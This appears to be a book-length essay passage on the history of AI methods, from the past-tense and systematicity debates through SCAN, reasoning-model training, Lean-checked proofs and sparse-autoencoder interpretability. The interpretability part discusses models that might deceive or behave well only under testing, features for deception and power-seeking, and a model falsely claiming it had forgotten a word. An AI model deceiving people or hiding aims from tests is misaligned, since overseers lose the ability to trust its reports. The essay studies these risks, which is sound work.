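Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, gave the past-tense task to the kind of network that had just become standard in machine translation. The network read a verb one sound at a time and produced its past tense the same way, so it didn't need triples of sounds. They trained it on about 80% of 4,039 English verbs, kept the mixture of verbs the same throughout training, and compared it with a program that learns explicit rules from examples.

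| Verbs | Rule learner | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, new | 100% | 98.9% |
| Irregular, seen in training | 0% | 97.6% |
| Irregular, new | 0% | 28.6% |
| All new verbs | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The second row overstates the network's advantage, because Pinker and Prince had assigned known irregular verbs to memory, and a rule learner with a list of exceptions would have got them all right. On new verbs the two programs were about equally accurate, but the network had no built-in knowledge of English sounds and was far more accurate than the 1986 network. Its errors on new irregular verbs were forms like "throwed", which a person would also produce for an unfamiliar verb, and it never blended forms into something like "ated".

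That answered the objections to the old coding and error rate. Individual verbs switched between right and wrong during training, somewhat as they do in children, but there was no general dip in accuracy. Kirov and Cotterell also conceded that their network could probably learn to say words backward.

They then compared both programs with 24 people who had made up past tenses for invented verbs such as "rife" ("rifed" or "rofe"). The network's probabilities matched people's choices somewhat better, with correlations of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, against 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule learner. But Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same network repeatedly and found that the correlation changed from one run to the next. When they pooled the runs, treating each as one speaker, the network fitted people's answers worse than an older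 rule-based model did. So by 2019 a network could form past tenses, but there was still no good evidence that it formed them the way people do.

### An argument from John and the girl

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general case in 1988. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, were not concerned with any particular network or its error rate. (CIFAR helped to pay for Pylyshyn's work on it.) Their main argument runs as follows:

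1. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". The same is true of thinking the two thoughts. They called this property systematicity.
2. It is not a coincidence. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, but no native speaker is like that.
3. Symbols explain it. If a thought consists of parts that keep their meaning, and the mind has a way of combining them, then whatever can build the first thought has all it needs to build the second.
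4. Networks do not guarantee it. One could have a unit for "John as lover" and another for "John as beloved", with no more connection between them than between either one and "has a handle". Such a network could have the first thought and be incapable of the second.
5. A designer could build a network so that the two always go together, by giving it parts and a way of combining them. But then it is a symbolic system that happens to run on a network.
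6. Networks are therefore either wrong as a theory of the mind or a theory of its hardware only.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the assumption behind step 4. Connectionists had already made several attempts to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divided the two camps. Others built networks to meet the challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) noted that it was generally unclear whether they had succeeded. Step 5 is part of the reason, since critics could call any successful network a symbolic system in disguise.

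Step 3 is weaker than it looks. Symbols make systematicity easy to arrange but, like networks, do not guarantee it. A programmer can easily write symbolic rules that accept "John loves the girl" and reject "the girl loves John". A symbolic theory therefore also has to explain why human minds have rules that produce systematicity rather than some other set. Nobody in this exchange had measured how systematic a trained network was.

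### Turning systematicity into a score

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands paired with the actions that carry them out. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" becomes a left turn followed by a step. They trained recurrent networks, similar to those used for translation, on part of the set and tested them on the rest, and the results depended on how they divided it.

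| Commands held back for the test | Best score, approximately |
|---|---|
| A random selection | more than 99% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 21% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1% |

In the last test, the networks had learned "walk twice", "run twice", "look twice" and the meaning of "jump", but they could not carry out "jump twice", which is trivial for a person who knows the words. "Turn left" was easier because the left turn also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained on that action in many combinations.

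Fodor and Pylyshyn had said networks would be free to do this, and an ordinary test would easily have missed it, because the score on random commands was more than 99%. In 2023, however, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a network trained differently behaved much like people. The network was a transformer, a design from 2017 that relies on attention instead of reading a sequence step by step. Each training exercise had its own small invented language, with a few examples and some new commands to interpret. If "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "wif fep" should mean three of whatever "wif" is. The meanings changed with every exercise, so memorizing them was useless, and the network had to get better at combining parts.

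On a test of this kind, 25 people gave the expected answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The network also made some of the same mistakes, such as matching each word to exactly one circle. It scored more than 99% on the "jump" test that the earlier networks had failed, but it still failed on sequences longer than those in its training.

The researchers used symbolic grammars to generate the exercises, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could raise this as an objection, but nobody built symbols or rules into the network itself. The result makes it plausible that systematicity can come from practice. If it can, step 2 of the argument is right and step 3 is only one possible explanation.

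### Language models and grammar

A large language model is a network, now usually a transformer, that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Such models write fluent and almost always grammatical English, though nobody gave them a grammar. Researchers test their grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here" and "the keys to the cabinet is here". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 such pairs. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is far smaller than later models, chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with about 89% for individual people.

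The models may have made some of these choices because they had seen similar sentences. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) therefore used invented words, as Berko had. The models mostly judged more than 80% to 90% of the sentences correctly, even when the invented word had never appeared in their training text. This is probably because they treated a final "s" as a sign of the plural on any word. That is fairly close to the "any word" variable that Pinker and Prince had found missing from the 1986 network, at least for this one pattern.

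Their other worry, about saying words backward, returned in 2023, when Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in a newspaper essay that programs like ChatGPT can learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. If so, these programs could not explain why human languages are the way they are. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text in ways not found in any human language, for example by reversing it, shuffling the words or placing a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. Then they trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions.

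This was good evidence against Chomsky's claim as he had put it, but it concerned only English. In 2025 *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, by Imry Ziv and colleagues, extended the experiment to more languages and more alterations. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real language and its impossible counterpart about equally easily, and its learning curves did not separate the real languages as a group from the impossible ones. The models may have some bias toward the patterns of human language, but at present it looks too weak and uneven to explain why those patterns exist.

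Linguists disagree about what the success of language models shows about human language. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued that the models show a system can acquire much of linguistic structure from use, with graded preferences instead of strict rules, though they do not replace theories of that structure. They added that linguists can experiment on models in ways they can't on children. A common objection is that large models train on trillions of words, while a child hears something like 100 million by the early teens, so a model's success does not show that a child could learn in the same way from so much less.

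The dispute over the English past tense has continued with Spanish verbs. The verb *poner*, "to put", has an extra *g* in *pongo* ("I put") and throughout the present subjunctive (*ponga*, *pongas*), but not in *pones* ("you put"). *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared transformers with 107 Spanish speakers, who saw two forms of each of 15 invented verbs and supplied a third. The models learned the irregular pattern, but none extended it to new verbs as the speakers did. Corkery and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about English in 2019, with an older kind of network.

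### What the arguments in principle were worth

Networks won the dispute over how to build machines that translate, transcribe or write. It is still an open question whether people's knowledge of language consists of rules, of something like a network's weights, or of rules that a network of neurons carries out. Better translations do not answer that question, so Chomsky's old objection to statistical models applies here too.

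The critics of 1988 were right about a good deal. They said that networks might know a word but fail to combine it with others, and tests on the SCAN benchmark showed this failure thirty years later. They also asked whether networks would learn patterns that no human language has, which researchers are still testing. These objections helped connectionists because each described a specific failure that researchers could look for and try to fix.

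Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments would have misled a funder who used them as forecasts, although for a long time they seemed accurate. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, written in 2002, reported that neural networks had generally processed language worse than conventional models and often generalized poorly. Yet networks took over translation within fifteen years, and the argument about John and the girl doesn't account for the text, chips and new designs that made this possible. It compares what two kinds of system can guarantee, whereas a funder applying Laudan's test would compare how quickly each is improving.

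The arguments were more useful for deciding what to measure. SCAN cost very little to build because a short program generates all of its commands. A funder who took Fodor and Pylyshyn seriously could have paid for a similar test soon after 1988 and tracked yearly scores, instead of following thirty years of argument about whether networks could be systematic at all.

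## Computing power, and the return of reinforcement learning and formal proof, 2016 to 2026

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not consider the falling price of computing in their argument. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thought this fall in price explained most of the history of AI, and researchers still argue about the advice he based on that view in 2019.

### The bitter lesson

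In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton concluded that general methods able to use growing amounts of computing, mainly search and learning, win in the end "by a large margin". He observed that researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which makes building in human knowledge of the problem the obvious way to improve results. This helps at first, but computing gets cheaper. If the price of a calculation halves every two years, the same money buys nearly three times as much computing by the end of a three-year grant, and about 1,000 times as much after twenty years.

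His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game.

Sutton picked these four fields after their outcomes were known, and the examples relied on human knowledge more than he suggests. Deep Blue judged positions with a formula of about 8,000 features, which its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. In convolutional networks, human knowledge had moved from the rules into the design of the network. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people had designed these networks so that an object's position in a picture would matter less.

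In 2020, Google researchers tested how long such knowledge stays useful by training a transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of pictures than a convolutional network, to label photographs. With ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When they first trained it on 300 million pictures, it did better than those networks. Sutton would expect this, but it took 250 times as many pictures as well as more computing, and cheaper chips do not increase the supply of photographs. His lesson holds best where data is plentiful, or where a computer can generate it, as in a game.

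### Ideas that suit the machines

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ideas that don't suit them can look like failures for decades. Neural networks succeeded when researchers found that chips made for video games could train them.

Hooker expected specialized chips to make unusual ideas more expensive to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to language models, arguing that chips built for transformers could keep researchers from developing text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps, even if it would be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful and recommends that researchers develop algorithms for future machines before they are widely available.

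The two essays suggest different questions for a funder looking at a program that is failing now. Sutton's suggests asking whether results improve when the program gets more computing and nothing else. Suppose a learning method has an error rate of 40%, which falls to 30% with ten times the computing and to 22.5% with a hundred times. A rule-based rival has an error rate of 20% and has not improved in years. The learning method is still behind, but if the trend continues, the next tenfold increase will bring its error rate down to about 17%. The funder can pay for that increase to test whether the trend holds.

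Hooker's argument is a reason to check whether the program has had a fair test. The Stanford Research Institute's perceptron group had not, because it spent its first four years without a computer for simulations. But supporters of any failing program can blame the machines, so that excuse justifies funding only if they can describe the machine they need and what results they expect from it.

### Learning from reward

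In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number, called a reward, for how well it went, and adjusts itself to make choices that earn high rewards more likely. Nobody has to supply the right choice, but the reward may come late. A Go program makes a hundred or more moves before the game is decided, and one game can't show which moves led to the result. Over many thousands of games, though, good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses. Arthur Samuel of IBM used a form of reinforcement learning in a checkers program in the 1950s.

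Go was hard for search alone because a player has about 250 possible moves each turn. AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, used neural networks to narrow the search, much as Dendral had used chemists' rules. One network learned from 30 million positions in games between strong players to predict the next move, and was right 57% of the time. It then played against earlier versions of itself, with winning as the reward, and the improved network beat the original in 80% of games. A second network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

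In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. The next year a version trained without any human games beat the one that had played Lee by 100 games to none. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Sutton's view, but Go has exact rules and a definite result, so a computer can play millions of games against itself.

### Why OpenAI gave up its robots

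OpenAI tried to do the same with physical objects. In 2019 its robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and a network trained by reinforcement learning moved the fingers. The network had practiced for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in a simulator that kept changing conditions such as the cube's size and the friction, so that a real cube would be one more variation. The real hand succeeded 60% of the time with cubes that needed 15 turns, and 20% of the time with the hardest ones.

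OpenAI then closed its robotics team, in October 2020 according to *Bye Bye Bots*. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had worked on the hand, revealed the closure on a podcast in 2021 and attributed it to a lack of data. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes him as saying that "we can make a gigantic progress whenever we have access to data", which other fields had but robotics lacked.

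In Oitzman's *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (2021), Zaremba says he believed in the team's approach "quite strongly", but that it lacked some components needed for general intelligence. In Laudan's terms, he still accepted much of the program but had stopped pursuing it. This was sensible for a laboratory with limited money, which could download more data as text in a day than a robot hand could produce in years of handling cubes. The decision was about where reinforcement learning could get its data. OpenAI began hiring for robotics again in 2024.

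VentureBeat's 2021 commentary *AI Weekly OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* came close to predicting what happened in between. It suggested that OpenAI might apply reinforcement learning to language and code, and later take the resulting systems back to robots.

### Sixteen tries at a problem

Reinforcement learning returned in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 but gave few details of its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its model, R1.

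In a simplified version, the model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer. A program gives each solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. DeepSeek first tried this on a model that had only learned to predict text. On a 2024 American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, the model's score on a single try rose from 15.6% to 71%.

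Two things had changed since the 1990s, and one was the starting model. Language models had acquired enough skill from human text to solve problems now and then, which a network with random weights would practically never do. These occasional successes matter because if all 16 solutions are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. This happens in only 1% of rounds for a model that solves a problem a quarter of the time, but in nearly every round for one that succeeds once in a million tries.

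Most of a trained model's ability may come from the starting model. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models hundreds of tries at each problem and found that the models solved at least as many problems without reinforcement learning as with it. The training had mostly made them reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. This result applies to the models and training runs of the time, and longer training may add more ability.

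Checking answers had also become easy. A computer can compare two numbers, or run a piece of code on test cases, millions of times a day without anyone having to handle physical objects. Alexander Wei of OpenAI told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground because people can more easily agree on whether a proof is correct than on the quality of a poem.

But a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and many research problems ask for a proof, so there is no final number to compare. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which discusses ten such problems, that it was hard to tell whether an answer was correct without expert review. Experts are far too slow to supply rewards for millions of attempts.

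### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013, is now the best known. Its users write both the theorem and the proof in a formal language.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone first defines a number as even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. The two numbers are then *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*. The proof must supply a whole number that gives their sum when added to itself, so it supplies *a* + *b* and cites the laws of addition that turn (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) into (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*). Lean's kernel, a small program at its center, checks that every law has the cited form and applies here, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. If the proof supplies *a* × *b* instead, the kernel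 rejects it.

Formal proof is a purely symbolic form of AI. One of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist of 1956, searched for proofs in formal logic, but the number of possible proofs grows too quickly with their length for this kind of search to get far. Programs that check finished proofs worked well because they avoid the search, but people had to write out every step, and few mathematicians thought this worth the trouble. Thomas Hales and his collaborators spent from 2003 to 2014 on a formal version of his proof about the densest way to stack balls.

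Neural networks could quickly write pages of plausible mathematics, but with mistakes that took an expert hours to find. A formal proof checker catches such mistakes in seconds or minutes, and its result can also serve as the reward in training.

### From AlphaProof to exotic spheres

DeepMind combined reinforcement learning and formal proof in AlphaProof. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean, and a system based on AlphaGo's successors tried to prove or disprove each one, then trained on every proof that Lean accepted. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because the system could still practice on it. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them.

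By 2026 the models were also translating their solutions into Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, reports that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's ordinary prices, and that the model then wrote a Lean proof of each. In September a group of 10,000 AI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* page, mathematicians were confident in the result because it had been checked in Lean.

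Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem means what its author announced, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of the August results. If someone announced a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but formalized only the claim that some even number above 2 is, Lean would accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a proof.

A milder version of this happened with Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In March 2026, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues used Lean to check the much easier case of a field whose particles do not interact (*Formalization of QFT*). On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results that included the existence of Yang–Mills theory, and called the manuscripts "a form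 of raw research data". Five outside experts, including Douglas, began their review with the definitions.

The committee published its verdict in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that, for a problem like this, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on, which proof checkers do not test for.

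On December 4 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, with no corners or creases in the correspondence. The Lean proof establishes one exception, which is enough to refute it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many exceptions, a claim the Lean proof does not cover.

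The main paper reaches its result differently from the Lean proof, using tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted but regretted that nobody had yet checked this argument in Lean, and invited readers to try it with their own AI systems.

### What came back

The Logic Theorist's designers thought that a program could reason by searching through symbols under fixed rules. In the systems of 2026, a neural network finds the proof and fixed rules check it. Lean's success is therefore weak evidence for the old claim that intelligence consists of such rules, and no evidence that expert systems would have worked with more of them. OpenAI's robotics team had expected to go far with reinforcement learning and self-generated data. Reasoning models do learn from their own attempts, but only after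 training on an enormous amount of human writing.

Neural networks came back with more of the original method intact, so AlexNet's success did support what their inventors had believed. One way to check whether a new system's success supports an old method is to remove that method from the system or run it alone. AlphaGo's network without any search won 85% of its games against one of the strongest search programs then available, and the full system was far stronger still, so neither the network nor the search deserves all the credit for beating Lee Sedol.

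Parts of a research program can be worth keeping after people have given up hope for the whole. A funder in 2013 who was sure that hand-written rules would never lead to general intelligence could still have had good reason to pay for the Lean proof assistant.

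## Interpretability moves from neurons to sparse autoencoders, 2017 to 2024

Because Lean checks each proof, no one needs to trust the network that wrote it. Most other uses of AI, such as giving advice or managing a company's computers, have no similar check. People judge these systems mainly by their behavior, and a model that had learned to deceive could behave well during testing.

Much of the appeal of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, is that it might reveal deception or hidden aims that behavioral tests would miss. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) described the ambitious goal of listing every feature of a network, meaning every property of the input that it represents. With a complete list, researchers could start to argue that nothing in the network would make it deliberately deceive people, and they might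 also find dangers that nobody had thought to test for. A partial list would be much weaker evidence of safety, because it might omit the dangerous features.

### Reading neurons one at a time

Thirty years after Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined NETtalk's hidden units, Chris Olah and two colleagues at Google studied the units, usually called neurons, of networks that label photographs. Their article *Feature Visualization* (2017) described a method that starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make one chosen neuron more active. The resulting image gives a clue to what the neuron detects.

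Olah then moved to OpenAI, where his group studied InceptionV1, the network Google had used to win the 2014 ImageNet contest. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he proposed first understanding all the neurons, then the weights that connect them. *Curve Detectors*, an article from the same project, argued that researchers might be able to reverse engineer the whole network if every neuron and circuit turned out to be meaningful.

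The group's best example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The pictures made to activate them contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle took over. Each curve detector had positive weights from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from those at the opposite angle. Finally, the researchers used this explanation to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. This last test is probably the most convincing, since a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

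A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads. Some neurons respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right, and each group suppresses the other. Neurons in a later layer respond to heads facing either way. The researchers were surprised that training had not produced a cruder method, such as responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

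These claims are testable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing a weight. But Olah and his colleagues admitted that researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. They compared interpretability to Kuhn's description of a field that does not yet have a paradigm. Some researchers wanted a benchmark, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and his colleagues preferred the standards of natural science, by which a claim about a circuit is true or false whether or not it is useful.

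### Cats, cars and Korean

InceptionV1 also had a neuron that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. They are a serious problem for Olah's second step. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied a small language model. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One of the researchers scored how well he could explain a sample of neurons, which were mixed with items from a new method so that he did not know which were which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning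 he could not even form a hypothesis about it.

OpenAI automated the same kind of judgment in 2023. A language model wrote an explanation of each neuron from text that activated it, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. In his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who started the study, recalls that it found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

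A low score can mean that the neuron has no clear meaning or that the explainer is not good enough, and neither study could fully separate these possibilities. Many researchers took the scores as a reason to stop using the neuron as their basic unit. In Lakatos's terms, they kept the core assumption that networks consist of understandable features joined into circuits, but gave up an assumption in the protective belt, that each feature normally has its own neuron.

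### Five features in two dimensions

The replacement was the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Olah's group had proposed it in 2020 because of a car detector in InceptionV1. This neuron responded to windows above wheels, but in the next layer the information about cars was spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers thought that this saved neurons and did little harm as long as dogs and cars rarely appeared in the same place. (Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah, now thinks they misread it.)

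Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen, at least in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were on most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was off 90% of the time, it kept all five, representing them as arrows in a plane that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

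Number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon, and say that each arrow has length 1. The network stores an input by adding up the arrows of the features that are on. To read a feature, it measures how far the total extends in the direction of that feature's arrow:

| Features on | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
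| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network can clean this up by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with 0. In the first row only feature 1 is left, which is correct. In the second row only feature 2 is left, which is wrong, because it is off and the other two are on. These errors matter little if they are rare. If each feature is on 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together only 8% of the time. If each is on half the time, this happens 81% of the time.

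A large network can represent many more features than it has neurons. A layer with 1,000 neurons has only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Features in these directions interfere little with one another. Each neuron contributes to many features, so it appears polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was very unclear how much of this applied to real networks.

 

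Bricken and colleagues then found that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. They trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still had several meanings. Suppose, for example, that four equally common contexts are each followed by a different word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only in the first context, its state identifies the next word a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three possibilities, for an average uncertainty of 1.19 bits. If it is on in the first two contexts, its state always leaves two possibilities, for an uncertainty of 1 bit. Training favors the second arrangement, in which the neuron has two meanings, because it predicts better.

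A polysemantic neuron was therefore only weak evidence of superposition. Theorists still study the hypothesis, though *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them. The most popular tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the network being studied. An activation is the number a neuron outputs for a given input. The SAE rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a much larger set.

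Suppose a layer has two neurons, and on some word their activations are 3 and 4. The SAE has three features, A, B and C. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is by multiplying the activations by weights, adding a bias and replacing any negative result with 0:

| Feature | Weights | Bias | Sum | Feature's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| B | −2, 1 | 0 | −6 + 4 = −2 | 0 |
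| C | 3, 4 | −20 | 9 + 16 − 20 = 5 | 5 |

The second half, the decoder, has a direction of length 1 for each feature: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.8) for C. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activity and adds the results. Here that gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original activations.

Training adjusts all these weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the features' activities

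The first part rewards accuracy. The second rewards sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once, and λ sets how much this matters. With λ = 1, the same two activations could lead to any of these results:

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A at 3 and B at 4 | 3, 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C at 5 | 3, 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
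| C at 4.5 | 2.7, 3.6 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

Using A and B amounts to describing the layer neuron by neuron. The penalty is lower when the SAE uses C alone, so if the combination of 3 and 4 keeps coming up, training favors giving it a feature of its own. Afterward, someone has to work out what C means from the texts that activate it.

In the last row of the table, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder reports C as weaker than it is, an error researchers call shrinkage. Later designs reduced it, for example by penalizing the number of active features instead of their size. The penalty for C is then the same at 5 as at 4.5, so understating C no longer lowers the loss.

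### From 512 neurons to a commercial model

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and focused on one with 4,096 features. They divided each feature's activity into ranges from weak to strong and scored each range separately on the 14-point scale. The median score was 12, compared with 0 for the neurons.

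One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text on which the feature was active and 98% of the text on which it was strongly active. No single neuron did anything similar. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using it. A second model, trained from different random weights, had a nearly identical feature.

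This was a success by Lakatos's standard, because the superposition hypothesis implied that models would have understandable directions even where individual neurons made no sense, and researchers found them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by a separate group, reported similar results in other models at about the same time.

Eight months later, Anthropic applied the method to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each word or piece of a word. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had trained only on text. When the researchers held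 this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

Changing a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, is called steering. It also worked on less obvious features. One feature responded to errors in code, such as a misspelled variable name, but not to misspelled English. Strengthening that feature made the model report an error in correct code.

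Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, flattery, seeking power and biological weapons. In one test, they asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. When they amplified a feature for inner conflict, the model gave the word and said it could not forget it. The researchers warned against reading too much into such features, since a model can represent lying without doing it. For example, a model trained on novels would need a feature for betrayal to follow their plots.

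The results also showed that the list of features was far from complete. The model could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of its 34 million features were never active in a large sample, leaving about 12 million working features. Rarer concepts needed larger SAEs. The researchers estimated that an SAE would need about a billion working features to have one for something mentioned once in a billion words, and that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing than training the model had. For anyone who hoped to rule out deception by checking a full list, the computing required was a bigger obstacle than any single missing feature.

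Outside researchers could not examine Claude's activations, and few could afford to train SAEs on a large model. In 2024, Google DeepMind therefore released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, whose weights anyone can download. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap. The SAEs cover every layer of two models and selected layers of a third. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its largest language model of 2020.

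### What the scores could measure

Researchers compared SAEs mainly by two numbers. One was the average number of features active at once, where fewer is better. The other was how much worse the model predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced a layer's activations. In Bricken and colleagues' main example, this replacement worsened prediction 21% as much as removing the layer did, so they said that the SAE recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. Their largest SAE recovered 94.5%.

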